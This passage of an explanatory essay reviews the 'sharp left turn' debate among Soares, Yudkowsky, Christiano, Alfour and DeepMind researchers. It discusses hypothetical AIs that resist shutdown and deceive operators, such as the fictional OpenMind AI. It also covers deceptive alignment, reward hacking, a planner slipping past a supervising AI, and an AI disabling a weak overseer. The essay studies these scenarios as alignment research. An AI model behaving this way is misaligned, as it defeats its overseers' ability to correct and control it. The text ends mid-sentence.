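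Soares called good capabilities an "attractor well", a region that systems slide into from many different starting points, and called the goal its "free parameter". A commenter who shared his view compared capabilities to the Grand Canyon and human values to a teacup. A ball can land almost anywhere in the canyon and roll to the bottom, but it has to land very precisely to end up in the teacup. If the ball is carrying a teacup when it starts to roll, the cup will probably break.

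Soares's main evidence for the well was that natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight. Commenters also passed on an argument by Ronny Fernandez, who had tried to find short descriptions of various things and thought that ideal agency has one, while human values and corrigibility do not. If so, a search that favors simple solutions would find agency much more easily than either of the others.

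Other readers doubted that general capability is an attractor, or at least that it is a strong one. One had looked for firm foundations of good reasoning in probability theory, the scientific method and consequentialism, and each time had found less than expected. Another granted that thinking accurately and pursuing goals coherently might share a structure, but asked why an AI should acquire both at about the same time. Matter and energy are equivalent, this commenter pointed out, yet making a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than people can generate. Similarly, an AI might be superhuman at science long before it pursued any goal coherently. This objection restates Ngo's position from 2021. The attractor argument does not answer it, because it gives a reason to expect AIs to develop general capability, but not to expect them to acquire its parts in any particular order.

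A third reader thought there might be an attractor for values too. On this view, any mind with conflicting values has to weigh them against each other, and the process would resemble human moral reflection. But that would only help if similar reflection led to similar conclusions from different starting values.

The free parameter explains how an AI could come to have the wrong goal, and the claim about incentives is meant to explain why the AI would resist correction. Yudkowsky summed up the second claim as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and he called corrigibility "anti-natural" to consequentialist reasoning. He compared training an AI to be corrigible to teaching a system that has worked through many sums that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give this answer on problems like those in its training, but on new problems far outside that training, a system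 that really understands addition will very likely go back to 444. The comparison depends on accepting shutdown conflicting with good planning as much as a false sum conflicts with arithmetic, and the main support for that is MIRI's failed attempts to define a corrigible agent.

### The OpenMind story

Soares's worked example describes a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in many video games and simulated worlds. The company finds that the AIs readily pursue objectives its operators describe in English. It trains them to let game characters in the role of operators remove them from play. It also trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in the building game Minecraft, as practice in having little impact, and to answer moral questions such as whether to poison an operator's opponent. All of this works, and the team concludes that alignment was easy.

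Then one of the AIs takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained the AI not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and in Soares's account this lesson carries over to the new domains. The company had also trained it to accept shutdown, but that lesson does not carry over. The AI now aims to stay on and will deceive its operators if that helps.

The company's tests would not have distinguished the two lessons beforehand. Soares argues that they differ because wishful thinking spoils plans of every kind, so an AI that gets better at planning has more reason to avoid it. Shutdown also spoils most plans, so the same improvement gives the AI more reason to prevent it. The AI may have learned only to give way when a certain type of character approaches. Once it understands how being switched off would affect its aims, that habit has to compete with everything else it knows about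 achieving them.

The story illustrates the claim but gives no evidence for it, and it leaves out what happens inside the AI during the turn. A later reviewer of the post suggested a mechanism. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of heuristics that together roughly serve some goal. A more coherent agent would score better, so gradient descent moves the network towards one. But this agent would store its goal differently, and gradient descent does nothing to transfer the old goal to it. The new agent therefore may not share the alignment that developers observed in the heuristics. The reviewer thought the change might resemble grokking, in which a network switches, sometimes suddenly, from relying on memorized examples to using a general rule.

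This mechanism is more specific than anything in Soares's post, though the reviewer admitted to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well. If the company is still training for good conduct when the new agent emerges, the agent has to score well on that training too, which rules out some goals. The mechanism then leads to disaster only if many of the remaining goals are bad, or if the agent behaves well in training because it knows what the training rewards.

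### The evolution analogy

Soares called human evolution his "central analogy". Natural selection shaped apes for inclusive genetic fitness, but they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of fitness, because they were unable to reason about it. When humans gained that ability, they did not start eating and having sex on the basis of fitness calculations. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with such a calculation.

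In a footnote, Soares added that clever people are eager to have more accurate beliefs, but not to rewire their brains so that they care about food only as a means to reproduction. He likewise expected that what makes other minds generally intelligent would not make them want what their makers wanted.

Yudkowsky used the same history to argue about timing. He dated farming to about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and noted that it did not immediately break the link between human behavior and fitness. The link broke later, when people acquired many new technologies, including contraception, in a short time, and many of the assumptions behind it failed together. If AI follows this pattern, a general intelligence could behave well for most of its development and still go wrong near the end.

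The analogy shows that an outer optimizer can produce a general intelligence that doesn't pursue the measure it was selected by. It doesn't show whether AI training will do so, and both men knew that readers would raise this question. Yudkowsky expected some to point to the genome's limited capacity, as Ngo had. He answered that human evolution is the only observed case of an outer optimizer producing general intelligence, and that people should be wary of explaining it away. Soares conceded that developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust the training. Pope later denied that the two processes are similar enough to support the inference, and Cannell denied that humans are a failure by evolution's measure.

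### Where the argument stops

Soares introduced the term "sharp left turn" in a sentence that begins by saying he is summarizing his point "instead of arguing for it". He argued least for the leap itself. He gave reasons to think that general capability is an attractor and that goals are not, and he gave the evolution analogy, but he mostly just predicted that an AI will move into that attractor abruptly and will be powerful enough by then to threaten the world.

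Soares described how the argument about the leap usually went. People told him that before a small team could build a world-threatening AGI, a larger actor such as a state would have a slightly weaker one and use it to keep any single AI from taking over. Soares would answer that natural selection also worked continuously, yet humans broke sharply with the earlier trend, for instance in how fast and high they can fly and how much cargo they can carry. His opponents would then say that natural selection is not an intelligent designer, that humans were not so far above the trend, or, like Ngo, that culture made the difference. Soares ended his account there, remarking that people who don't believe in the hard problem will certainly not tackle it. That is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it isn't evidence that a leap will happen.

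One commenter asked whether, if capabilities rose gradually, developers could keep training an AI as it improved and correct each alignment failure as soon as it appeared. The commenter saw two limits to this approach: people could no longer judge the AI's outputs beyond some level of capability, and a less careful developer could always raise capabilities all at once.

Yudkowsky's list contains an argument that doesn't depend on a sudden leap in capabilities. Safe training differs greatly from dangerous use, even if the AI moves from one to the other slowly, and some temptations arise only in dangerous use. An AI can't really consider overthrowing its creators until it could succeed, and Yudkowsky expected that training against the behavior in a toy version would produce only local patches that would break later. The DeepMind team soon separated the claim about the leap from the claims about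 alignment, which makes it easier to see that a reader can reject the first and accept the others.

Soares also said that a sharp left turn does not require recursive self-improvement. An AI could take one by redesigning itself, but he meant something more like intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Humans outstripped other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains. A commenter replied that humanity as a whole did improve itself, because language let many brains work on one problem and writing let them store knowledge outside their heads. If this is right, the human case is weaker evidence that a leap can happen without self-improvement, although people improved how they worked together, not the design of their brains.

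### Evidence for and against

In another footnote, Soares raised the objection that his claim is unfalsifiable, since he meant to keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence came in that it is easy. He answered that he was naming in advance some results he would not count as evidence either way, mainly that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. By analogy, he noted that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this gives no particular reason to think that enhanced chimpanzees would be more likely than enhanced squirrels to give up their hunger drives once they understood genetic fitness.

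This answer is fair, though limited. If a theory of general capability predicts that a model will answer moral questions well whatever its goals, then good answers can't count against the theory. But Soares also admitted that his view has an "inconvenient" property. He thought that most of the early evidence was already in, so people who were still skeptical would probably remain so until it was too late.

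He named three things that could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model. He might also see AIs pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not describe these thresholds and only hoped to recognize them. A full superintelligence that had never taken the turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. The claim is therefore falsifiable in principle, but nobody could have used the 2022 post to show him wrong in practice, because he stated no threshold for the one test that would come in time. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for an advance prediction the year before, and the post did not provide one.

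The request that Soares expected came in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should now think alignment easier than they used to. He said they had expected it to be hard to specify human values in a form that people could inspect and use, and that GPT-4 could now identify good outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person. He did not claim they had thought AIs would fail to understand human values. Yudkowsky replied that he had always distinguished accurate beliefs from preferences, and had only ever thought it hard to shape the preferences. Another commenter pointed out that people can also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves part of the alignment problem.

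Yudkowsky did treat some developments as evidence. He thought that the success of deep learning made alignment much less likely to work, because the resulting systems are so opaque, and that the central role of language models improved the odds slightly. But one participant asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not have them, and what observation would distinguish the two. If good answers show only that a model knows what people want, MIRI's position needs another way to measure whether the model wants the same things, and neither of the 2022 posts proposes one.

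Joe Carlsmith was more reassured by existing systems in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. If today's models behave well because of a tangle of strange drives quite unlike human ones, he found it plausible that more powerful systems could behave at least as well for equally strange reasons, much as image classifiers can be reliable enough without seeing as people do. He and Soares differ on whether the drives behind today's good behavior would survive as systems became better planners, since Soares would expect them to break down.

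## Soares and Christiano on whether research plans face the problem

In July 2022 Soares, who had complained that almost nobody was working on the sharp left turn, reviewed the roughly fifteen research plans he knew of. He judged that at least nine either assumed the problem away or aimed to avoid it. About three, all supported by MIRI, addressed part of it, and one or two more might help if they succeeded far better than he expected. He would have started to like the odds if a hundred largely unrelated projects had been working on the problem, even while expecting each one to fail.

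Soares asked much the same question about each plan, namely what would keep the desired property in place once the AI's capabilities leapt ahead. One proposal was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares answered that nobody knew how to build even an AI that would go on making as much diamond as possible after the turn. Diamond is a far simpler target than truth because it is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice.

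Soares wrote most of these criticisms as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. He had misunderstood at least the truthfulness proposal, which two of the researchers behind it said they had never offered as a solution to the hard part of alignment. Shah and Ngo, whom he had merged into a single speaker, disagreed with him about how likely the problem was. Shah agreed that his plans would not help much with a sharp left turn, but said he had left it out because he thought it unlikely. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20 percent. For both, "assuming the problem away" was a prediction about AI that Soares's post did not set out to argue against.

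### A reporter for what the model knows

Christiano replied in the most detail, about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), his project at ARC. The project starts from the fact that a model can contain information its outputs do not reveal. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers train a network to predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. To predict well, the network has to track what happens in the room, including when a thief takes the diamond and props a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted picture looks fine, but the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in the network's internal activity, where nobody can read it.

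ARC wanted to train a reporter, a second output on the same network that uses this internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers would train it on cases in which they know the answer. But two different reporters would get a perfect score: one that translates the information in the network's activity into an answer, and one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled, and the developers cannot train on those cases because they would be fooled too and label them wrongly.

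The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* has an example of the second kind. A user asks a language model whether it is now completely honest, and it answers yes because the user is likely to believe that. The user then asks for a superintelligent insight, and the model answers that all problems are the fault of people the user already dislikes.

The network also changes throughout training, so the reporter has to change with it. Christiano usually thought about this one step at a time. Given a truthful reporter Rₜ for the parameters θₜ after t steps of gradient descent, the task is to find a truthful reporter Rₜ₊₁ for θₜ₊₁. If developers start with a truthful reporter and can always do this, they will still have one at the end of training, however capable the network has become.

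Soares thought the plan was for the reporter to raise the alarm as soon as the AI began to contemplate deception. One ARC researcher corrected him, explaining that ARC did not rely on asking an AI whether it was deceptive, because the AI might not know. ARC wanted answers to a narrower set of questions, enough to tell whether an action's consequences would be good.

### Where new abilities come from

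Soares's first objection to ELK was that an AI's largest gains might not come from gradient descent. People acquired most of their technology through culture, without matching changes in their genes, and he expected something similar in AI. In the notation above, the AI could become far more capable while θ hardly changed. Developers who planned to correct bad behavior with further gradient steps might then be unable to do so, at least quickly.

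His other objection was that the AI's concepts might become unreadable. He imagined somebody scanning our ancestors' brains throughout evolution. This person decodes the visual system and keeps up well as far as the primates. Then our ancestors invent language and abstract mathematics, and tools for seeing what an animal sees are little use for following a thought about topology. A reporter might fail in the same way, at the point when the AI began to outgrow its training. If the reporter did keep up, it would probably have to go through a sharp left turn itself, and the developers would need some way to keep it honest.

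Christiano had already thought about capability gains from outside gradient descent, and in a long comment he described several ways they could arise. A model might, for example, run its own search for hypotheses that fit its data. Aligning this search seemed to him much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers cannot adjust the search directly and have to train the model to align it. For this to work, training must reward the model for aligning the search, and an aligned search must be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He tentatively thought ARC's methods would meet the first requirement if they worked at all, but he could not judge the second until the methods were clearer.

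Patterns of thought might also compete for influence inside a model, and the winners could come to control it even though the model never predicted that they would work well. Christiano thought this problem might be trickier. One possible solution was to give the model a deliberate search powerful enough to find whatever the competition would have found, which he considered difficult but not obviously impossible.

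The case closest to Soares's scenario is a model that works out better ways to think or designs new algorithms. Christiano answered that an aligned model will try to stay aligned. He applied this to the evolution analogy, arguing that if people had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to develop a culture that produced more of it. Such a model could still fail, just as people who want humanity to flourish may build an AI that wants paperclips. But it would see the danger and work on it, and Christiano thought researchers should try to put it in a good position to succeed, as they would for future people facing their own alignment problems.

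This reply shows how much the first objection depends on Soares's other claims. If the model is genuinely aligned before the turn, it is not obvious that capability gains from outside gradient descent would undo that. Soares expected the alignment to be shallow, so the model would not try to preserve it. But then the flaw existed before the new abilities appeared, and their source matters less.

Christiano could find nothing in the second objection except the claim that ELK might be unsolvable, or perhaps a repeat of the first objection, and he called the discussion "just too vague to be helpful". He wanted Soares to describe a specific computation that would keep tracking the world in new situations while the reporter stopped tracking the computation. He looked for one himself and found no case that seemed fatal. He acknowledged that Soares could reasonably make the same complaint about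 ARC, whose hopes for solving ELK were also vague.

He also anticipated the objection that people understand any example they can write down, but the danger comes from kinds of thinking they don't understand. Researchers can take a fact about reasoning that people happened to discover, pretend that nobody had, and check whether the method would still work. This partly tests the method on alien thinking, although the researchers still have to come up with the facts.

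John Wentworth, whose research on a common format for concepts was one of the few projects Soares praised, argued against Christiano that stating the problem concretely may itself be the hard part, so a researcher who works only on clear failures will miss the important ones. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant that people could discuss examples of the difficulty and say why each one defeats a particular method, not that the problem had to be formalized. He compared ARC to a cryptographer who fixes a known weakness in secure communication while a skeptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

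Christiano's best point against Wentworth was that existing alignment plans failed for reasons people could spell out. He knew of none that got past those problems and then failed in a way only the phrase "sharp left turn" could describe. The idea could still be right, but it therefore needed an argument that did not rely on a pattern of observed failures.

### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano had described a more basic disagreement in June, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's list. He agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity, and that no current plan was likely to work without much revision. He also thought that an AI learns an accurate model of its environment more robustly than it learns to be nice, which comes close to Soares's claim that capabilities generalize better than alignment.

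Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. He accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, and standards of interpretability (understanding how a network works internally) that they could not yet meet. He thought they could even study in advance how an AI might change its behavior to look more aligned than it is. He worried more that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. In his view, this made the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

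Yudkowsky had also treated the move from low to high intelligence as a drastic distribution shift. Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff in 2021, saw no need for such a jump in any foreseeable way of building AI, because developers could keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increased. He therefore thought animal breeding was a better analogy than natural selection. He expected that people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly people then ran the breeding program carefully, he thought it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

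Christiano stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them, and his breeding example is a guess about an experiment nobody has run. He also concedes in the example that the method eventually fails. But the example explains why he emphasized continuous training so strongly, because each generation has to align only the next. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, people were still arguing over whether methods need only carry over from one model version to the next, and one critic replied that the tests were not keeping pace with the models.

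### Feedback loops and phase shifts

Christiano discussed these questions more concretely with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture on Slack on 11 December 2022, and the transcript was published in 2023. Alfour expected developers to race each other and spend only 1 to 5 percent of their total investment on alignment, and he doubted that much of that money would reach useful work. Christiano expected 5 to 50 percent. He also thought that concern about the risks would delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad scenario.

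Alfour thought researchers would get too little feedback on their work, because ideas such as intelligence and corrigibility are too big and abstract to break into testable parts. He therefore expected them to be bad at predicting phase shifts, by which he meant changes in how an AI represents what it knows. For example, a model might store information in notes on the internet, where interpretability tools that look only at its parameters would miss it. Christiano asked whether such changes happen often or only once. Researchers can study frequent changes in existing models, but if there is only one, somebody has to explain why it should come at about the time AI becomes dangerous.

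Reward hacking is when an AI gets a high score in ways its developers did not intend. Christiano was almost certain that researchers could study it in the laboratory first. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. He thought that if this problem arose at all, there was a more than 50 percent chance that researchers could study it in advance.

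Alfour then described a supervising AI that helps people judge another AI's plans, and does it well for plans that reach up to a day ahead. The planning AI gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes a disastrous plan, which the supervisor approves. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to do this without the supervisor learning it too, since in the simplest version of his scheme they are two outputs of one network and learn from the same experience. Alfour suggested that the planner might look for techniques online, try nine that fail and find that the tenth works. But the supervisor would see those results too, so this did not explain why it would fall behind.

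Alfour's real worry was about the larger system formed when a model works with notes, tools and other programs. More of the thinking then takes place outside the model, and the whole system may come to pursue something the model itself never aimed at. He thought people had moved further from genetic fitness in this way as they acquired language, writing and computers. Christiano granted that even a model with pencil and paper could, in principle, disempower everyone without representing that fact internally. He broadly agreed that interpretability and training on human feedback do not help with this.

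Christiano was not sure how close this was to what Soares meant by the sharp left turn, but it does supply some of the detail he had asked Soares for. A reporter that reads only the model's internal activity cannot report a plan that exists only in the model and its notes together.

Christiano still did not think the problem should be the priority. He argued that someone who worried, before writing was invented, that writing would change human values could have left most of that problem to later generations. Alfour objected that AI would go through such changes much faster. Christiano replied that AIs would also work on the solutions faster, so Alfour needed a reason to expect the problem to outpace the solutions. They agreed that this was probably their main crux, but moved on because Alfour thought the 20 minutes they had left were not enough to discuss it.

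They discussed what evidence would make companies slow down. Christiano had in mind an experiment in which an AI behaves well under a weak overseer until it is smart enough to disable the overseer, with no failed attempts beforehand. He thought this would persuade the leading laboratories if other tests showed that a real takeover was possible but unlikely. Alfour expected people to dismiss it as a laboratory result. Christiano pointed out that such experiments could also miss a failure that appears only in more capable systems. If human raters train an AI not to seize control, the training may fail only once the AI is beyond human level. A weak overseer in the laboratory might not expose that failure, because language models have already absorbed so much human judgment from the internet.

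## How DeepMind researchers broke the claim into parts

Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind, thought that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had explained in much detail why capabilities should generalize further than alignment. On 29 June 2022, two weeks after Soares's post, he published a list of the arguments for and against that he could find or think of. Over the next five months, he and his colleagues split the sharp left turn into claims that readers could accept or reject separately, and eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated every point on Yudkowsky's list. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Krakovna, 2022) collects the posts.

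### Kumar's list

Kumar found nine arguments for the claim and seven against it. Several of the nine restate what Soares and Yudkowsky had written about attractors, corrigibility and human evolution. Another is that companies earn more by improving capabilities than by improving alignment, and that data about the world is cheaper and more plentiful than data about what people want, so capabilities will get more of the effort.

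Kumar also cited an experiment on goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as well as before. Kumar counted such demonstrations as weak support. They show that the failure is possible, but the agents are far too simple to show what a general intelligence would do.

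Kumar listed several arguments against the claim, including a reply to Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at wrong goals. Developers also train models on people's preferences, so bad conduct raises the loss just as bad predictions do. Kumar added that AI could help produce enough of this data, and of enough different kinds, to constrain even a superhuman system. He also listed the argument that alignment may need much less learning than capability does, because a model that already understands what people want only has to learn to pursue it. For example, training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while teaching it to write good summaries cost thousands.

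The summaries are evidence that developers can direct a model with little effort in a job where people can judge the results. Soares had predicted that this kind of success would come before the turn, so it doesn't count against him. Another of Kumar's counterarguments challenges Soares more directly by denying that the leap will happen. Kumar argues that if companies work hard on every profitable field, including bioengineering and psychology, no field will build up much untapped ability. Developers could then test their methods on slightly weaker AIs before relying on them for slightly stronger ones.

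In the comments, John Wentworth argued that the list had missed the main reason to expect alignment to lag. He said that developers who train on human approval can correct the training only when they recognize that approval has stopped matching what they want, and people often miss such problems even in hindsight. Whatever the developers use to find faults is therefore the real feedback signal, and it is also a poor one.

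Alex Turner, who later worked on safety at DeepMind, objected that a model does not necessarily aim at the feedback it gets. He argued that feedback matters because it strengthens some ways of thinking in the model. If developers penalize a model whenever they catch it lying, it may become honest or learn something stranger. After the two talked in person, Turner accepted the more limited point that nobody can align an AI just by watching its behavior and adjusting the training, without some theory for interpreting what they see.

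### Three claims and two optional ones

Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong published their breakdown on 12 August. It has three main claims. The first has two additions that increase the danger but are not necessary to the argument.

| Claim | Content | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI's capabilities generalize to many domains that its training did not cover | General intelligence has a simple core |
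| 1a (optional) | Capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time | Gains from intelligence are highly correlated |
| 1b (optional) | They generalize in a sudden transition rather than gradually | Many skills may be waiting for one missing skill |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition | Alignment has no simple core, and corrigibility conflicts with good planning |
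| 3 | People cannot prevent the transition or align the AI during it | The world cannot coordinate to avoid building AGI |

Claim 1 is necessary because nobody is going to train an AI to disempower humanity, so an AI able to do it must have gained the ability from training on other things. The change doesn't have to be sharp, since a slow one would still be a disaster if alignment techniques stopped working and people could not fix them in time. Claim 3 allows for a slow change because it includes several ways to fail. People might miss the transition because it is too fast or because they aren't paying attention, or they might see it and fail to make enough progress.

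Most of the mechanisms proposed for claim 1 involve learning or reasoning outside gradient descent, as human culture developed outside genetic evolution. Some came from Christiano's reply to Soares, and others were new. A model might write documents to itself, or search for the prompts that make it perform best. Gradient descent might also find a general learning method that replaces a collection of narrow tricks and learns much faster.

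The DeepMind team also considered how long a model can think. A model with a memory gathers knowledge over time, and its alignment might hold only until that knowledge reached a critical point. Withholding a memory might not prevent this, because the model's outputs change the world and its later inputs then carry information about those outputs. A model might also read an explanation of step-by-step reasoning and then do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. Developers who had tested its alignment only on the shorter period would not have checked whether it held over the longer one.

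The team suggested that a sudden transition could happen if one missing skill was holding back many others. A model might be good at programming, persuasion and planning but not know that it is an AI in training. If it then acquired situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how its training and deployment work, its other skills would not improve, but it could use all of them in plans that take its own position into account. Few-shot prompting is a mild version of this, since a few examples in the prompt can bring out an ability the model already had. Developers who align a model only by changing its parameters cannot control this kind of change, because the parameters stay the same.

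These mechanisms make a leap easier to imagine but don't show that it is likely. One reader pointed out that humans meet the conditions of claim 1, which shows that such an intelligence is possible. But the claim also requires that AI developers be likely to find one. The August post gave no mechanism for claim 2, which Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Shah took up in November.

### A plan for getting through the turn

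The November post assumed that a sharp left turn would happen and considered the most promising plan for surviving it, which is to find a model with good goals before the turn and rely on it to keep those goals as its capabilities leap ahead. Soares had asked of every research plan what would preserve the desired property during the turn. In this plan, the model itself would preserve it, with some help from people. If that works, it may not matter that interpretability and other techniques fail during the turn.

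The team wanted a model to acquire good goals before situational awareness, because a model with bad goals that knows it is in training has a reason to behave well until the training is over. Developers would restart the search if they found bad goals, early signs of deception, or awareness in a model without goals, or if they saw a leap coming before the model was aligned. If they found good goals without awareness, they would train the model to be aware.

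This procedure requires better tools than anyone had. Interpretability researchers could show how a network stores simple facts, but not what it is trying to achieve. The team also acknowledged that among models that look equally good, deceptive ones may far outnumber aligned ones, which would make an aligned one hard to find. Even if developers correctly forecast a leap, the forecast would not tell them whether the model about to make it was aligned, so if they restarted every time, they might discard an aligned model.

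The second half of the plan relies on an argument that pessimists usually make. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop others from changing that goal, because a later version with different aims would not pursue it. This is an advantage if the model's goals are good. Such a model might even reject new ways of thinking that it expected to change its goals.

To do this, a model must be able to think about its own goals before it becomes a powerful general planner. If claim 1a is true and all these abilities arrive together, the model won't have that chance and the plan fails. The DeepMind team thought it more likely that some reflection comes early, because people who are bad at planning can still predict that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers, and language models could already discuss goals when asked. The team was less sure what human history implied. Human values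 survived the invention of language and writing, but perhaps only because evolution kept favoring people who cared about relationships and status.

A commenter objected that the plan guards against the wrong failure. The commenter argued that the model would keep its old goals through the turn, but that pursuing them would stop producing what people want, because doing what people want was never the best way to achieve those goals. Krakovna answered that a model sufficiently committed to being helpful would ask for feedback when its concepts changed. In another reply, the researchers conceded that they had set the problem aside by assuming good goals at the start. This means that most of the difficulty lies in finding a model with good goals before the turn, which the plan has no reliable way to do.

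### The poll of eight

The team released *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) on the same day as the breakdown. Eight members anonymously rated each of the 43 points on Yudkowsky's list on a scale from agree to disagree, and many added comments. They spoke for themselves and not for DeepMind.

The DeepMind researchers largely accepted the danger. Most agreed that human ability is not an upper limit for AI, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that the methods AIs use to solve problems we want solved also work on problems we don't. They also tended to agree that training on a precise objective does not by itself produce a system that pursues that objective, and that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning. They rejected Yudkowsky's view that the world needs a pivotal act, at least if that means one decisive move by a few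 people. They also rejected his claim that surviving worlds would already have a plan.

The team split on the points closest to the sharp left turn:

- Point 13 says that many alignment problems will not appear at safe levels of intelligence. One respondent expected many to appear early and many only later. Another expected demonstrations of the problems in time.
- Point 15 says that fast gains in capability are likely and may break many of the conditions alignment depends on at once. Some agreed, one adding that fast need not mean discontinuous. Another doubted the fast gains but accepted what would follow from them.
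- Point 21 says that capabilities generalize further than alignment. One respondent mostly agreed but drew hope from people, who do manage to extend their values to new situations.
- Point 22 says that intelligence has a simple core and alignment does not. One respondent thought that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment, and another that some system might have alignment as an attractor.

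The most direct comment on Soares's claim was about point 12, that high intelligence is a drastic shift from lower intelligence. One respondent mostly disagreed with the point because it relied on the sharp left turn, "which doesn't seem that likely to me".

The DeepMind researchers admitted a flaw in their poll's design. It had only one scale, but people often agreed with a statement while disagreeing about how much it mattered for the risk. On point 23, about corrigibility, one respondent agreed with the statement but rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's reason for caring about it, the idea that every capable system tends towards pure consequentialism. High agreement on this point is therefore weak evidence of whether the team expected incorrigible AI. The published tables also sort the answers to each point separately, so nobody can check whether the people who doubted point 15 also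 doubted point 21.

The team turned the disputed points into a list of cruxes: whether capabilities will increase smoothly, whether developers will know how capable their models are, and whether AIs will become useful for alignment work before they become good at deception. In a later review of the poll, Krakovna wrote that the best language models seemed surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability, and that their skill at deception so far lagged a little behind their usefulness. She thought opinion had probably stayed the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the poll, and no other group had run it.

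Krakovna also reviewed the breakdown and still endorsed it, writing that producing it had helped her understand the idea "better (or at all)". But she now saw the sharp left turn as a special case of the team's consensus threat model, a broader account of catastrophe that eight members had published in November 2022. That model includes claims 1 and 3. It doesn't require capabilities to generalize suddenly or all together, and it needs only a weak form of claim 2. For example, interpretability might be a sound approach but still fail to detect a model's deceptive reasoning because nobody had made the tools good enough. In Krakovna's view, a person can therefore reject most of what is distinctive in Soares's claim and still expect much the same disaster.

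### Whether anyone could see a turn coming

Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, who both studied language models, worked on one of the poll's cruxes in 2022. They looked at BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. On seven of its tasks, accuracy stays low as models grow and then rises sharply, so the abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. But the probability that the models give to the right answer rises smoothly over the same range, even at sizes where they still get almost every answer wrong.

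The arithmetic is the same as for Shulman's long chains of reasoning, but with pieces of an answer instead of steps. If the model gives each correct piece the probability p, it gets all k pieces right with probability pᵏ, and the logarithm of that probability is k log p. With ten pieces, the model gets the whole answer right about 0.1 percent of the time when p is 0.5, 11 percent when it is 0.8 and 60 percent when it is 0.95. Someone who counts correct answers sees no progress and then a jump. The logarithm rises from −6.9 to −2.2 to −0.5, so someone who tracks it can see progress long before the jump. Perez and Nanda proposed tracking power-seeking and situational awareness in the same way, before models are capable of either. They later clarified that the method might show whether such a behavior is coming, but not when.

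Several commenters doubted even that. One noted that the smooth curves all look alike, and that Perez and Nanda had not shown the curves for tasks on which models never improve. If those curves also rise smoothly, a rising curve does not predict improvement. The same commenter pointed out that results depend on the prompt. On a test named Web of Lies, models of every size scored about 50 percent with the standard prompt, no better than guessing. When researchers prompted them to reason step by step, scores rose with size from about 45 percent to nearly 100 percent. A flat curve can therefore miss an ability that a better prompt would reveal, much as the DeepMind team had suggested when describing how a sudden leap could happen.

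Another commenter suggested that a fair test would be to hide the large models' results from someone and see whether they could predict those results from the small models. Perez and Nanda had not done this. Nanda expected abrupt changes inside networks to be important because his work on grokking had linked them to new circuits forming.

It is also unclear what to measure. Anyone can check the probability a model assigns to the right answer on a test question, but nobody has an equivalent measure of a model's ability to hide what it can do. Perez suggested asking models directly what they want, but this would fail with a deceptive model, whose answers would not reflect what it would do.

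### Continuity as a working assumption

By 2025 DeepMind's safety plan assumed smooth progress, a crux of the debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Krakovna, Varma, Turner and Nanda are among the co-authors. The plan depends on this assumption, which amounts to rejecting claim 1b. Shah and colleagues grant that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem.

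Continuity lets the researchers test their methods on each generation of models, correct mistaken assumptions as they show up, and prepare only for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next few increases in scale. They leave novel risks from superintelligence and the drift of a system's goals to future work. Soares's claim is largely about those two subjects, so the plan postpones much of the problem he raises.

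The assumption puts no limit on speed. If C stands for capability, K for computing power and R for research effort, it says that C = f(K, R) for some function f without large jumps. The rate of progress over time is then

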